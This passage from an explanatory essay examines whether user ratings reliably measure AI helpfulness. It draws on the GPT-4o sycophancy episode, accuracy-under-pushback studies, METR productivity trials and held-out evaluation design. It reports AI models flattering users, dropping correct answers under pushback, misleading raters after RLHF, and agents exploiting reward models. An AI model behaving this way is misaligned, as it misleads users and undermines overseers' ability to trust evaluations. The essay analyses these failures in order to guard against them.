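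The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because it changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the clicks contributed.

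Before OpenAI launched the new version, it did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and launched it based on the users' response. Because the trial measured approval, it was a poor check on a model that had learned to win approval.

More recent measurements suggest that flattery remains common. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was told to be mildly agreeable, and one was told to be strongly agreeable.

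| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy after repeated pushback | Cleared both sides of the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| Ordinary | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly agreeable | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly agreeable | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The last column shows how often the model told both people in a conflict that they were not in the wrong. It covers 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each person's side.

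In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They didn't rate either agreeable version significantly higher than the ordinary one. When another 198 people used the models for feedback on their emails, the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

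A developer who chose by these ratings would reject the version that best withstood pressure, and would have little reason to prefer the ordinary version to one that abandoned nearly every correct answer. But the raters never saw the factual questions used to measure accuracy, so they weren't knowingly choosing inaccuracy. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so an assistant that disagreed more gently might have kept both its accuracy and its ratings.

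Warmth strongly predicted which partners people preferred in Coins, but it may carry a similar risk. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper reporting that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

A finished model's flattery may not come from training on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured flattery at each stage of training in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. Most of the flattery was present once the models had learned to imitate example replies, before any preference training. Preference training raised flattery in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points.

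This is a serious objection to blaming ratings for flattery in general. Ratings could still cause it in some cases, since a company that trains heavily on its own users' clicks may get a different result. Some of the example replies could also have come from models already trained on preferences, in which case ratings would have contributed indirectly.

Exact rates of flattery deserve some caution too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that a benchmark's results can differ quite a bit depending on whether the user asks a question or asserts something, and that researchers seldom check automated judges against what people perceive as flattery.

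### Misjudging the time saved

People can misjudge a collaborator even when it isn't trying to please them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

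For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed they had needed 80 minutes, but the measured average was 119.

They weren't bad at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But nobody did the same task with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Some also found the work easier with AI and may have mistaken that for working faster.

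These results are weak evidence about current tools, because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also warned against generalising to less familiar or smaller projects. METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

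METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. It thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025.

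Self-reports remain hard to interpret. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

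### What ratings are worth

One view is that perceived quality is part of what makes a good partner, because people stop using partners they dislike and then get no help from them. McKee and colleagues treat the choice between continuing with a partner and playing alone as a stand-in for the decision to adopt an AI system, and they value how it respects people's autonomy. When people play for fun, enjoyment is also a large part of the goal.

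The opposing view is that ratings are only fallible evidence of real help. The cases of the readers who approved wrong answers and the developers who thought they were saving time support this view. Even a refusal to work without AI shows only that people want it, not how much time it saves.

A simple calculation shows how far each view holds. If a share u of people keep using a partner, and each of them gains h from it (including any enjoyment), the average benefit is

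u × h

A partner worth 10 points that 40% of people keep using provides an average of 4. One worth 7 points that 80% keep using provides 5.6, so the more likeable partner does more good. But if a partner misleads people so badly that it is worth −2 points, raising its use from 40% to 80% doubles the average harm, from 0.8 to 1.6. Likeability therefore increases whatever good or harm a partner does, and we can't always tell from ratings alone which it is doing.

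How much to trust a rating depends on what people are rating. They are the best judges of their own feelings, but not of facts they can't check or of what would have happened without the AI partner.

| Quality | Can the person judge it? | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration, comfort, feeling in control | Yes | See whether they choose to play on |
| Understanding the partner | Partly, since they may feel they understand it and be wrong | Ask them to predict its next move |
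| Accuracy | Only with enough time and knowledge | Compare with known answers, or ask experts with no time limit |
| Time saved | Not reliably | Assign tasks at random to be done with or without the partner |

A developer can't use a score to refute someone who says an agent made them feel ignored. But if the same person says the agent saved them an hour, the developer still needs to measure the time.

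### Measures kept out of training

Developers should therefore keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials look good.

Keeping a measure out of training is not enough if it shares the training reward's weakness. Wen's group trained on automatic rewards and collected human verdicts only afterwards, but the models still misled people. The researchers found the errors because they also knew the correct answers.

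Suppose a developer trains an Overcooked agent on predicted ratings. The developer could hold two measures out of training, ratings from new players and the number of extra soups people deliver with the agent compared with cooking alone. If predicted ratings rise but new players' ratings don't, the agent is probably exploiting the reward model, and the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint or collect more comparisons. If new players' ratings rise but the agent adds no soups, it has become more pleasant to play with but no more useful, which may be fine if people are playing for fun but not if they want help.

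Automatic detectors can't yet replace such checks. Wen and colleagues adapted a method for finding signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but hardly better than guessing on the models that had learned through RLHF to mislead people.

A held-out measure also loses its value if developers keep retraining until an agent passes, because a bad agent can pass a noisy test by chance. Developers can use some checks repeatedly during development, but they should save at least one for the final candidate and run it with people who have not played with earlier versions.
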